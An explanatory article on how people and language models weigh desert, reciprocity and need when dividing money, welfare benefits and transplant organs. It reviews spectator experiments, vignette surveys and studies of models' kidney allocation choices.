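# Desert, reciprocity and need in language model allocation decisions

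## Three kinds of claim, and how people weigh them

Distributive justice is the field of ethics and social science that studies how to divide scarce goods fairly. People who divide money, medical care or public benefits usually give some weight to what each claimant has done, who has helped whom, and who is worst off. Economists and sociologists measure those weights with games played for real money and with vignettes, which are short descriptions of cases followed by a question about who should get what.

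Researchers now put the same games and vignettes to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They disagree about whether models give less weight than people do to past conduct and past favors, and whether the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is the cause. They also disagree about whether such a difference would be a fault when a model advises on medical triage or welfare benefits.

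### One pot of money, five principles

Desert is a claim to more or less of a good because of what one has done, such as effort, contribution or blameworthy conduct. Reciprocity means answering help with help (positive reciprocity) and harm or unfairness with a penalty (negative reciprocity). Need is a claim based on how badly off a person is, or will be without the good. Two further principles do not depend on such claims. Equality means giving everyone the same share or chance, whatever their conduct or condition, and efficiency means choosing the allocation with the largest total benefit, whoever receives it.

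Suppose two workers, Ana and Ben, spend a day packing boxes. Ana packs 80, Ben packs 20, and the buyer pays $100 for all the boxes. Ben is poorer and needs $70 to get through the week, while Ana needs $30. A third person has to divide the $100 between them.

| Principle | Relevant fact | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Boxes packed | $80 | $20 |
| Need | Money each one lacks | $30 | $70 |
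| Equality | None | $50 | $50 |
| Reciprocity, if Ben once did Ana a $20 favor | The unreturned favor | $60 | $40 |
| Efficiency, if moving money wastes some of it | The loss in transfer | $80 | $20 |

The last two rows need extra facts. Without a history of help there is nothing to reciprocate; with one, Ana returns $20 out of the $80 she produced. Efficiency does not favor any division of a fixed sum, since $100 is $100 however it falls. It matters once transfers cost something. If the buyer has already paid by the box, and each dollar taken from Ana puts only 50 cents in Ben's pocket, the total is largest when nobody moves anything. (If one counts wellbeing instead of dollars, an extra dollar probably does more for Ben, and efficiency then points the same way as need. Experiments do not always keep the two apart.)

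Most people land somewhere between these splits. With no favor to return and no loss in transfer, one can write Ana's share as a weighted mix:

Ana's share = 0.80 × D + 0.30 × N + 0.50 × E

D, N and E are the weights on desert, need and equality, and they add up to 1. The formula is meant as an explanatory aid and doesn't assume that people compute it. It has a precedent in economics. In *Passive Inequality and the Dilemma of Meritocracy*, Günther and Freyer model a person torn between two ideas of the fair share, a and b, whose discomfort grows with the square of the actual share's distance from each. If α is the weight on a, the least uncomfortable share s solves α(s − a) + (1 − α)(s − b) = 0, which gives s = αa + (1 − α)b, a weighted mean.

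A divider underweights a claim if it changes an allocation less than people do when the strength of that claim changes and all else stays fixed. For example, a divider with weights of 0.5 on desert, 0.2 on need and 0.3 on equality gives Ana $61. If Ana and Ben had instead packed 50 boxes each, with Ben still poorer, the desert term would fall from 0.80 to 0.50 and Ana would get $46, a drop of $15. A divider with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gives her $51 in the original case and $48 in the altered one, a drop of $3. If a $15 drop is typical of people, the second divider underweights desert.

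The definition is based on a change because a single split reveals very little. A divider who puts 0.4 on desert, 0.6 on need and nothing on equality also hands out $50 each, since 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50. And if Ana and Ben had packed the same number of boxes, were equally poor and owed each other no favor, each would get $50 under desert, need or equality, so every set of weights would produce an equal split, and that split would show nothing about desert. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about the early experiments on inequality aversion, in which participants divided money that none of them had earned, so an equal split was fair on every view. The point also applies to a language model that splits a windfall equally.

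### What impartial spectators do

To study how people weigh desert, researchers need to vary it and ensure that the divider's self-interest doesn't affect the division. They can do both with an impartial spectator experiment, in which a person with no stake in the result divides a good between others. In an early version by the economist Konow, which Almås and colleagues describe, students in Los Angeles divided the earnings of two other people who had done a task. The students mostly divided the money in proportion to output, as in the $80 and $20 answer.

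*Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2016) used the design with nationally representative samples of 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Workers on an online platform completed short assignments. The researchers then paired them and provisionally assigned $6 to one and nothing to the other. Each spectator learned how the winner in one real pair had been chosen, and could leave the split alone or move money to the loser. In the luck version, a lottery had picked the winner. In the merit version, the more productive worker had won. In the efficiency version, a lottery had again picked the winner, but each dollar that reached the loser cost the winner two.

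Inequality is measured as the gap between the two final payments divided by their sum, which for two people equals the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It is 0 when both get $3 and 1 when one keeps all $6. Across the three versions, Americans left an average inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. According to the Almås and colleagues review, inequality rose by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway when performance replaced luck as the source of the gap. The cost of redistribution had no significant effect on Americans and only a weak one on Norwegians.

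Such averages combine people with quite different ideals. Egalitarians think it fair to pay both workers the same, whatever caused the gap in their earnings. Libertarians, in the narrow sense used in this literature, leave the initial earnings unchanged, even when a lottery determined them. Only meritocrats respond to desert, equalizing earnings when a lottery caused the gap but letting the better performer keep more when performance caused it.

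Each spectator saw just one version, so the researchers could not classify individuals and instead estimated the share of each type by country. The egalitarian share is the proportion who split equally in the merit version, and the libertarian share is the proportion who left everything with the lottery winner. The meritocrat share is the proportion who favored the winner under merit minus the proportion who favored the winner under luck. By this estimate, 37.5 percent of spectators in the United States and 42.5 percent in Norway were meritocrats. The countries differed much more in the other two shares, with more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway.

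These shares vary considerably between samples. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) compared four representative American samples and found 37 to 60 percent meritocrats, 9 to 40 percent libertarians and 9 to 17 percent egalitarians, with the rest fitting no category. In the pooled samples, participants' allocations had a Gini of 0.29 when luck had decided the outcome and 0.57 when performance had.

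The same study ran the experiment on 271 MBA students at Cornell University, who left more inequality than the general public in both conditions, with a Gini of 0.43 under luck and 0.61 under performance. But moving from luck to performance raised their Gini by only 0.18, compared with the public's 0.28. By the definition above, the MBA students underweight desert relative to other Americans, even though they tolerate more inequality. A comparison of models with people therefore has to separate how much inequality someone accepts from how strongly they respond to desert. The students also responded strongly to efficiency. Making redistribution costly raised their Gini by 0.21, compared with 0.01 in the one representative American sample with a comparable test.

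The initial split of the money matters too. In an experiment by Günther and Freyer, 543 American spectators undid about 80 percent of the inequality that came from a random draw and about 5 percent of the inequality that came from effort. Günther and Freyer classify 76 percent of them as meritocrats, 21 percent as libertarians and 3 percent as egalitarians. These spectators look far more devoted to desert than those above, but in their effort condition the initial $10 was already divided in proportion to the tasks each worker had completed, so a meritocrat had nothing to correct. A $6 to $0 split, by contrast, is far more unequal than a modest difference in output would justify. Each spectator also judged luck and effort cases side by side, which may have sharpened the contrast.

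Equal splits can also come from doubt about who performed better. Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2022), in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, told spectators only the probability that performance had decided the earnings, and found that this uncertainty led meritocrats to split more equally. A model in Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, explains why. If f is the share a spectator thinks the weaker performer should get, and π is the probability that the winner performed better, the spectator's best choice is to give the loser πf + (1 − π)(1 − f). For a spectator who believes in an 80/20 split, f is 0.2. The loser then gets 20 percent if the better worker certainly won, 35 percent if there was an even chance that a coin flip decided the winner (π = 0.75), and half if a coin flip certainly did. The spectator's commitment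 to desert is the same in all three cases, so a vignette that is vague about effort can make a firm meritocrat look like an egalitarian.

People also understand desert more broadly, and less carefully, than the philosophical definition does. *The talent paradox* (NHH, 2026) reports a large American survey by Bartling, Cappelen and others in which people accepted inequality from talent more readily than inequality from luck, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about what people can control. Andre (2021) found that spectators do not correct for how unequal circumstances shape people's choices, because they cannot know what would have happened under equal circumstances.

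The pattern is weaker outside rich Western countries. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Across all countries, the source of inequality mattered substantially more than the cost of redistribution, and countries mainly disagreed over whether inequality from luck is fair. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a news release on the version published in September 2026, reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. In an earlier summary of the data by Almås and colleagues, people outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality from luck and less from merit than people inside it, so they responded less to desert. A model could therefore give desert less weight than Swiss respondents do and about the same weight as Indian respondents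 do, so any claim that models differ from people should specify which people.

### Vignettes and the deservingness of welfare claimants

Spectators in these experiments move real money, whereas most tests of language models use hypothetical cases. The difference seems to matter little for human respondents. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found that high stakes did not significantly change measured fairness preferences. They also found that most respondents held intermediate positions rather than purely egalitarian or libertarian ones.

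A vignette study can come close to measuring the weights in the formula directly. Gilgen and Zangger (2025), in *From principles to practice*, asked a representative Swiss sample to divide 18,000 francs of monthly pay among three hospital employees whose characteristics varied at random. Respondents gave a very dedicated employee about 830 francs more than one who was not very dedicated. Having two children added about 300 francs to an employee's pay. Poor health, which the researchers meant as another sign of need, made no detectable difference.

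Respondents gave a doctor about 3,150 francs more than a cleaner, though this gap may reflect social status or habit as much as desert. They also gave women with Swiss names about 225 francs less than men with Swiss names, so human allocations contain weights that few people would defend as principles. Pay is also where one would expect desert to count most.

Sociologists have a separate vocabulary for welfare. The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed five criteria by which the public judges whether someone deserves help: control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need (CARIN). Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2020) argue in *R.I.C.E* that these overlap. Looking for a job, for example, can count as reciprocity or as a good attitude. They propose four criteria instead: reciprocity (past contributions only), identity, control, and effort to get out of the situation.

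A survey tested the two models with online panels in the United States and Germany. Respondents read descriptions of unemployed men and said what percentage of his former salary each man should receive. The descriptions varied six attributes independently, and about 750 respondents rated eight claimants each.

| Criterion | Question about the claimant | What varied | Effect on the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
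| Control | Is he to blame for his situation? | He resigned, or the firm laid him off | Among the largest in both countries |
| Attitude | Is he grateful? | He sees benefits as generous aid, or as an earned entitlement | Modest in the US, not significant in Germany |
| Reciprocity | Has he paid in? | One, two, four or eight years of contributions | Clear rise at eight years in both; at four years only in the US |
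| Identity | Is he "one of us"? | Country of birth | Lower for most immigrants, but not for Mexicans in the US or Austrians in Germany |
| Need | Does he depend on the help? | From no dependents to a partner and three children | Higher only with three children |
| Effort (four-criterion model) | Is he trying to recover? | From no job search to five or six applications a week | Among the largest in both countries |

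Control and effort are both forms of desert in the sense used here. Years of contributions are close to reciprocity, since people who helped the common fund now receive help from it. So desert carried the most weight, reciprocity a fair amount, and need surprisingly little.

The finding on need deserves some caution because every claimant in the study had lost his income, and the number of dependents is a rather weak measure of hardship. The four-criterion model fitted the data better than the five-criterion model in both countries, but this comparison is also less decisive than it looks. The five-criterion model had no term for job search, one of the two strongest attributes, although van Oorschot's account can place job search under reciprocity. Adding attitude and need to the four criteria did not significantly improve the fit in Germany and narrowly improved it in the United States.

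Americans seem to recognize claimants' need but still judge them less deserving on other grounds. Crabtree and Wehde (2022), in *Who deserves what and why during the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked respondents to rate recipients of traditional welfare on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher means more deserving. Recipients scored about 4.3 on need and 4.0 on control, meaning respondents thought recipients had little control over their circumstances. Recipients scored 3.1 on reciprocity and 3.2 on attitude, both below the neutral point of 3.5.

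### Four games

Vignettes suit desert and need. For reciprocity, researchers mostly use economic games, in which players make choices that affect one another's earnings.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, such as $10, and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. If the money is a windfall, neither player has earned it or owes the other anything, so giving measures generosity or a preference for equality. Desert is relevant only if the players first earn the money.

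In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers a split of the $10 and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who turns down $2 shows negative reciprocity by giving up that money to deny the proposer $8.

In the trust game, an investor with $10 sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much as they like. If the investor sends everything, the trustee receives $30, and returning $15 leaves the two with equal amounts. The trustee might return $15 to repay a favor or simply because they like equality. To separate these motives, an experimenter can compare that return with what the same trustee gives after receiving the $30 by chance.

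The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players has an endowment E and puts some amount c into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides it equally among all players, whatever they put in. Player i earns

E − cᵢ + (m/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

With four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each player receives 24, so the contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. The group earns the most when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. Reciprocity appears here as conditional cooperation, where players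 contribute when others do and stop when they do not. Some versions add a stage in which players can pay to reduce a free rider's earnings.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

The language models in these tests usually start as base models, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model continues a text in whatever voice the text suggests, so it can write as a harsh judge as readily as a gentle one. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, followed by preference training, in which raters or another model compare two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. In the classic version, developers fit a separate reward model to predict these choices and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some newer methods learn directly from the pairs of answers. Many current systems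 are trained further to become reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. None of these steps requires anyone to set a weight on desert, reciprocity or need. Preference training could still change how much weight the model gives each claim if raters tend to prefer answers that sound kind and avoid blame, because it adjusts the same parameters that the model uses when someone asks it to divide $100 between Ana and Ben.

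## The view that models refuse to allocate by desert

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 language models which of two patients should get the only available kidney when one of them had a habit that can damage the kidneys. The models held that patient responsible for the habit about as much as people do. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while most models left the decision to chance. The researchers call this a judgment–consequence gap, meaning that the models hold a person responsible for their plight but refuse to let that affect what the person receives. These results are the strongest evidence for the view that models recognize desert but decline to act on it.

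### One kidney, two patients

In every version of the case, both patients need a transplant. The operation nearly always works, and whoever misses out stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year. Patient A has no harmful habit, while Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly.

The researchers used two vignettes. In the judgment vignette, A has already received the kidney instead of B because of B's habit, and B has either stopped or continued the habit since the diagnosis. The model separately rates whether B is responsible for the habit, the organ failure, and not being selected, on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes").

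In the choice vignette, the model decides who gets the kidney. It can pick A, pick B or "decide randomly", a lottery option that leaves the choice to chance. In every version, B has stopped the habit, and B's doctor expects no relapse and the same recovery and life expectancy as A's. The patients are equally badly off and would benefit equally, so need and efficiency favor neither, and only desert favors A. The model also rates its agreement with four statements from 1 to 7: that it would be unfair to decide by B's habit, that B was responsible for the habit, that B was responsible for the kidney failure, and that B is at fault for missing out.

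Five developers released the 12 models between December 2024 and spring 2026. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven ran both with and without written reasoning, which made 19 configurations, 8 with reasoning and 11 without. Each configuration went through every version in ten separate sessions. The human answers came from two earlier online surveys based on the same cases, with 188 and 445 respondents.

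### Agreement about responsibility, disagreement about the kidney

In the judgment vignette, models and people gave very similar answers.

| Is patient B responsible for... | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning | Drop if B stopped (people) | Drop if B stopped (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the habit? | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| the organ failure? | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
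| not being selected? | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

On B's responsibility for the smoking habit, the average over all 19 configurations was 4.43, against 4.42 for people. Models with reasoning also matched people on the other two questions, while models without it attributed somewhat less responsibility. Like people, the models judged B about equally responsible for smoking whether or not B quit after the diagnosis, but they were clearly less inclined to say that B had only themselves to blame for losing the kidney if B had quit.

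People and models no longer agreed when they had to allocate a kidney. In the choice vignette, people gave it to A in 67.6 percent of cases and to B in 3.2 percent, and let chance decide in the remaining 29 percent. Models gave it to A in only 9.4 percent of cases with reasoning and 24.7 percent without. Across all configurations, models let chance decide in 82.6 percent of cases. B's particular habit made no real difference to either group's choices.

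The models also agreed that deciding by B's habit is unfair, rating the statement 5.6 out of 7. People averaged 3.9, which is close to neutral. The models' choices therefore fit their stated view of fairness. Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with the "value-action gap" that other researchers have found in language models, in which a model states one value and acts on another.

Two models broke the pattern. Llama-4-Scout was harsher than people, giving the kidney to A almost every time and never choosing chance. It contributes about 9 of the 24.7 percentage points in the average for the 11 configurations without reasoning, which would be roughly 17 percent without it. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human distribution, but it gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of trials. Nothing in the vignette favors B, so some of the model's apparent similarity to people may be noise.

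Hosseini and colleagues repeated the test with two other treatments, using smoking as the habit. In the lung cancer case, an expensive drug can extend life by up to ten weeks. In the hip replacement case, smoking did not cause the patient's arthritis but makes infection and poor wound healing after surgery more likely. Models gave the treatment to A in 12 percent of lung cases, 16 percent of kidney cases and 23 percent of hip cases, and the differences were not statistically significant. The higher hip figure came from a few configurations. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning always chose to allocate by chance in the kidney and lung cases but gave the hip operation to A in 85 percent of trials. This would make sense if it took the surgical risk to mean that B would benefit less from the operation, although the vignette said that B had stopped smoking.

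No human answers exist for these adapted questions, but both cases come from Swedish research. The hip case comes from *Right to recommend, wrong to require* (Björk, Juth and Lynøe, 2018), which surveyed doctors and the public about requiring smokers to quit before surgery. The lung case comes from *Are smokers less deserving of expensive treatment?* (Björk, Lynøe and Juth, 2015). Each respondent read about one woman with terminal lung cancer, who either smoked or had never smoked, and said whether to offer her the drug. Among the public, 84 percent would treat the non-smoker and 69 percent the smoker. Among doctors, the figures were 74 and 61 percent.

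These gaps are far smaller than the human preference for patient A in the kidney case, probably in part because nobody had to choose between two patients. In the Swedish data, members of the public who held the smoker responsible for her cancer were less willing to treat her than those who did not (64 versus 83 percent). Björk and colleagues found no such link among doctors, which parallels the models' behavior. But the doctors were still less willing to treat the smoker, for reasons the researchers could not identify, whereas most of the models gave both patients the same chance.

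### What patient B could have known

The choice vignette also varied whether B knew that the habit could cause kidney failure. In the first condition, B knew. In the second, B did not know but could easily have found out. In the third, B did not know, had no easy way to find out, and lived among people who mostly did not know either. Models treated the first two conditions similarly but were much more lenient in the third.

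| Models' answers | B knew the risk | B had no easy way to know | Largest difference between conditions among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair to decide by the habit (1–7) | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.14 |
| B responsible for the habit (1–7) | 6.38 | 3.87 | 0.03 |
| B responsible for the kidney failure (1–7) | 5.07 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| B at fault for missing out (1–7) | 3.82 | 1.45 | 0.61 |
| Kidney to A | 24.2% | 7.5% | about 9 points |

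Among models without reasoning, the share of choices for A fell from 37.4 to 12.6 percent. An appendix to the paper gives 30.6 and 10.3 percent without explaining the discrepancy, but the drop is about two thirds either way. In three other conditions, someone had wrongly told B that the habit was safe. Models treated this much like having no access to the information, and it hardly mattered whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI agent.

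These results complicate the claim that models underweight desert. Models start from a much lower share of choices for A than people do, but the weight they give desert is measured by how far their choices shift when B's culpability changes. B is less culpable if B did not know about the risk. That ignorance lowered the share of choices for A by about 17 points among models and about 9 points in the human survey, from 71 to 62 percent, so models responded at least as strongly as people to B's culpability.

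But the comparison probably exaggerates the models' sensitivity. Each human respondent saw only one knowledge condition, while each model session saw all of them in one conversation, which makes the contrast between conditions hard to miss. Models still cut their responsibility ratings sharply when the researchers asked every question in a fresh conversation, so the shared conversation did not create the effect, though it may well have enlarged it.

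Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models apply a textbook idea of informed consent. This fits the ratings for the kidney failure. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* sets out the common argument that patients are morally responsible for an illness if they knew the risk and could control the behavior. But informed consent fits the ratings for the habit less well. Someone who does not know that smoking harms the kidneys still chooses to smoke, and people's ratings reflected this, staying at about 5.95 in every condition. The models' rating dropped by 2.5 points. Sympathy for B seems to have lowered it, even though the missing information should barely affect responsibility for the habit.

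### Causing an illness and being to blame for it

Someone can judge that B's smoking caused the kidney failure without judging that B deserves blame for it. In research on inequality, Lewry and Lombrozo (2026) separate judgments of causal contribution from judgments of blameworthiness and obligation. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe the steps that lead from a judgment of causation to one of blame. An observer notices that something bad has happened and asks whether a person caused it and, if so, whether the person did so intentionally. Blame then depends on the person's reasons if the act was intentional, and on whether the person should and could have prevented the outcome if it was not.

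Patient B did not intend to lose a kidney, so on this account blame depends on the last two questions. A smoker who had no way of learning about the risk could hardly have acted to prevent it, and so deserves little blame. The models' ratings match this reasoning quite closely.

People's answers are the ones that look odd. Hosseini and colleagues explain them by saying that people often judge by intuition instead of reasoning about what someone knew, and they cite Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008) as evidence. But Cushman's results mostly support the opposite view. His participants read stories such as one about Jenny, who welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding and either does or does not expect the heat to burn the partner's hand. What the character believed explained 50 percent of the variation in how much blame participants assigned, and the actual harm explained 22 percent.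 People evidently can give great weight to what someone knew. They may have given it less weight in the kidney survey because each respondent saw only one knowledge condition, or because B's habit harmed B rather than someone else. Respondents still found B significantly more at fault for missing out when B had known the risk.

According to Hosseini and colleagues, models accept the causal judgment but stop short of blame. Their evidence is that models gave much lower ratings when the question asked about B's "fault" for missing the kidney than when it asked about B's "responsibility". But the two questions came from different vignettes, and the average for fault includes cases in which B had no easy way to know the risk. A closer comparison uses only cases in which B had stopped the habit and, for the fault question, knew the risk. With both scales converted to run from 0 to 100, models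 rated B's responsibility for missing the kidney at 48 and B's fault at 47, while people rated them at 54 and about 69. On these figures, the word "fault" made people harsher but did not make models more lenient.

In a statistical analysis of one human survey, B's access to information appeared to affect who got the kidney almost entirely through respondents' judgments of fault. Models assigned B less fault than the respondents did, so part of the models' reluctance to favor A may reflect milder blame rather than a refusal to act on blame.

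Differences in how responsible models and people consider B are unlikely to fully explain why they allocate the kidney differently. When B knew the risk, models rated B more responsible for the habit than people did, and only slightly less responsible for the kidney failure. Yet models gave the kidney to A in only 24 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for people.

Some writers on medicine also defend separating responsibility from blame. *The ethics of making patients responsible* distinguishes task responsibility, which a doctor assigns by asking a patient to follow a recommendation, from blame responsibility, which the doctor withholds if the patient fails to follow it. The article argues that this double standard is rational and good for treatment.

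### What written reasoning changes

In the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning moved the ratings closer to people's but the choices further away. On the five-point scale, it raised B's responsibility for the organ failure by 0.36 points and for not being selected by 0.56 points. It also raised the share of choices for chance from 81.5 to 88.0 percent, further from the human figure. This increase is evidence against the explanation that models chose chance because they had not thought the case through.

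Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between models and people. The evidence for this is weaker for the choices than for the ratings, because the shift in choices came mainly from two models. With reasoning switched on, the share of cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave A the kidney fell from 32.8 to 1.7 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini's share fell from 58.9 to 46.1 percent. The other five models chose A in 5 percent of cases or fewer even without reasoning, so they had almost no room to move further from people. Reasoning didn't move them closer to people either, although they had plenty of room to move in that direction.

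In 450 trials, the researchers also examined what five of the configurations wrote before choosing. In 279 of these, the model had rated B highly responsible and still chose chance. In 97 percent of those, it wrote that B was responsible, then cited fairness or equal treatment as the reason to set that aside. Arguments that responsibility should affect the allocation were rare. They appeared most often in the DeepSeek models' reasoning, which typically raised and then rejected them.

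So the models are clearly not overlooking B's conduct, but it is much harder to tell whether the appeal to fairness produced the choice. A model could choose randomly for some other reason and then justify the choice as fair, and the text would look the same. Hosseini and colleagues did not edit the reasoning to see whether the choice would change. For the two GPT configurations, they had no access to the internal reasoning and relied on explanations that the models wrote on request. They also sorted the texts mainly with a keyword program, which they describe as coarse, and an explanation of a choice to "decide randomly" is likely to include words like "fair" and "equal".

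They also report that the pattern is stronger in more capable models. The two frontier configurations chose chance in 98 percent of these trials, and the three lightweight ones did so in 72 percent. Most of this difference comes from GPT-5.4-mini, which chose chance in 41 percent of trials. The other two lightweight configurations did so in 87 and 89 percent.

### A commitment to equal treatment?

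Hosseini and colleagues interpret these findings as a stable commitment to equal treatment, of the kind egalitarian and contractualist philosophers defend. They think preference training may reinforce this commitment but does not fully explain it. The models' unfairness ratings are good evidence for this interpretation, and so is the fact that the pattern recurs across developers and medical cases. The researchers do not say the models are wrong, since there is no consensus that past behavior should affect who gets treatment.

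Elsewhere in the paper, though, they describe the same pattern as a deficit in turning moral knowledge into action. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a model that considers it unfair to allocate kidneys by past conduct, and declines to do so, has acted on its moral view.

One of their own tests suggests that the models' commitment may not be specifically to equal treatment. They reworded the lottery option for five of the models, which chose it in 79 percent of trials when it read "decide randomly", 78 percent for "leave it to chance" and 74 percent for "flip a coin". When the researchers replaced the lottery with "decline to choose", the models still chose that option in 59 percent of trials. Hosseini and colleagues stress the drop, which does suggest that equal chances affect the models' choices. But the models usually declined to choose even though declining gives neither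 patient a chance of anything. A reluctance to pass over B because of B's habit would explain this better than a commitment to lotteries.

The size of the effect also depends on whether the questions are asked together or separately. In the main experiment, the model answered all the scenarios in one session and could see its earlier answers. When the researchers asked each question alone, the model chose chance 64 percent of the time, down from 83 percent, and choices of A and of B both rose. Hosseini and colleagues say that the longer format does not inflate any key pattern, but this is hard to reconcile with a 19-point drop. Still, 64 percent is more than twice the human rate.

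The three-way choice may make a modest difference in weights look like a total one. A kidney can't be divided, and the options did not include a weighted lottery, such as a 70 percent chance for A. Suppose a respondent cares about both desert and equal chances, and picks whichever option has more weight. They would always choose A with a weight of 0.55 on desert, and always choose chance with a weight of 0.45. The choices therefore show which principle has more weight, but not how much more. The unfairness ratings are more graded, and the gap between them, 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale, is large but not absolute.

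It is also somewhat unclear whose opinion the models were giving. The researchers treated each session as a simulated study participant, giving the model a questionnaire and accepting only ratings and a choice in a fixed format. They did not ask for advice, as a doctor might, so the answers may not match what the model would recommend to a transplant team. The answers are probably not a good imitation of the public either, because a model trying to predict a typical participant should have picked A.

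Ten sessions with one model are also not equivalent to ten people, because models tended to repeat their answers. Depending on the question, the median configuration gave its most common rating 63 to 84 percent of the time. Hosseini and colleagues sensibly base their main comparisons on averages per configuration, which leaves 19 data points from 12 models. The people surveyed disagreed with each other, and almost three in ten of their choices were for chance. Most models thus gave an answer that a sizable minority of people also gave, but the models' answers varied much less.

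The human participants were mainly Western and educated, as the researchers point out. People outside rich countries give less weight to desert when allocating money. If the same is true for kidneys, the gap between models and people would be smaller in much of the world. Nobody has tested this with these vignettes.

The finding is also specific to patients who differ only in past conduct. In an earlier kidney study, where patients also differed in age, dependents and general health, models rarely left the decision to chance.

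## The view that the answer depends on how models are asked

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave nine models pairs of transplant patients, and nearly all the models chose the lighter drinker when drinking was the only difference. The models also rarely flipped a coin when given the option. Three of the four researchers later wrote the study in which models mostly left the kidney to chance. Together, the two studies suggest that a patient's past conduct can affect what models decide, depending on what else the case mentions and how the question is put.

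### Fourteen pairs of patients

The pairs came from an earlier survey of people. Each patient had an age (18, 32, 55 or 90), a number of drinks per day before the diagnosis (none to two) and a number of dependent children (none to two). In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one of these, with three pairs for each. The other five combined several differences, such as a 90-year-old who doesn't drink and a 32-year-old who has two drinks a day. Each model went through all 14 pairs in each of 60 conversations and had to pick one patient from every pair. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation.

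Like most people, the models generally favored younger patients and lighter drinkers. Eight of the nine chose the lighter drinker at least 83 percent of the time in every drinking pair, and usually 100 percent. The models agreed less about dependents. Most people, GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more children to support, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer.

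The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On average, 17.31 percent of people chose the less popular patient in a pair. Models departed from their own most common choice between 0.24 percent of the time, for Llama-3.3-70B, and 6.19 percent, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This compares a single model with many people, but Dickerson and colleagues argue that a hospital would consult a single model many times, so a patient whom one person in six would have chosen might never get the kidney.

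Some of the results are odd. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ninth model, chose the heavier drinker in two of the three drinking pairs and chose a 55-year-old over an otherwise identical 32-year-old every time. The researchers also repeated the test at other temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When one patient had one drink a day and the other had two, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in all 60 runs at the standard temperature of 1, but the heavier drinker in every run at 0 and at 2. Six other models also reversed their choice in this pair at 0.

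Randomness alone can't plausibly explain that. At a temperature of 0, a model gives its most likely answer, which should match any answer it gives every time at a temperature of 1. The reversals would make sense if the two patients had switched places in some runs, but the paper doesn't mention this. In separate checks, the researchers swapped the patients' positions, shuffled the pairs or put each pair in a fresh conversation, and the models' preferences changed almost exclusively in pairs with different numbers of dependents. The preference for lighter drinkers therefore looks fairly stable when a model has to choose.

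### Which attribute comes first

A second experiment tested how models weigh drinking against age and health. It used eight patients, one for each combination of young or old (30 or 70), light or heavy drinker (one drink a month or five a day), and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Each of the 289 people, and each of the 30 runs per model, compared all 28 pairs of patients. The researchers ranked the patients by how often each was chosen.

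Everyone put the two young light drinkers at the top and the two old heavy drinkers at the bottom. The middle places differed.

| Place | People | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Young heavy drinker, healthy | Old light drinker, healthy | Young heavy drinker, healthy |
| 4 | Old light drinker, healthy | Old light drinker, cancer | Young heavy drinker, cancer |
| 5 | Young heavy drinker, cancer | Young heavy drinker, healthy | Old light drinker, healthy |
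| 6 | Old light drinker, cancer | Young heavy drinker, cancer | Old light drinker, cancer |

Llama ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker, and DeepSeek ranked every young patient above every old one. Both rankings are lexicographic, meaning that one attribute determines the order and the others only break ties. People cared most about age but made exceptions, such as placing a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

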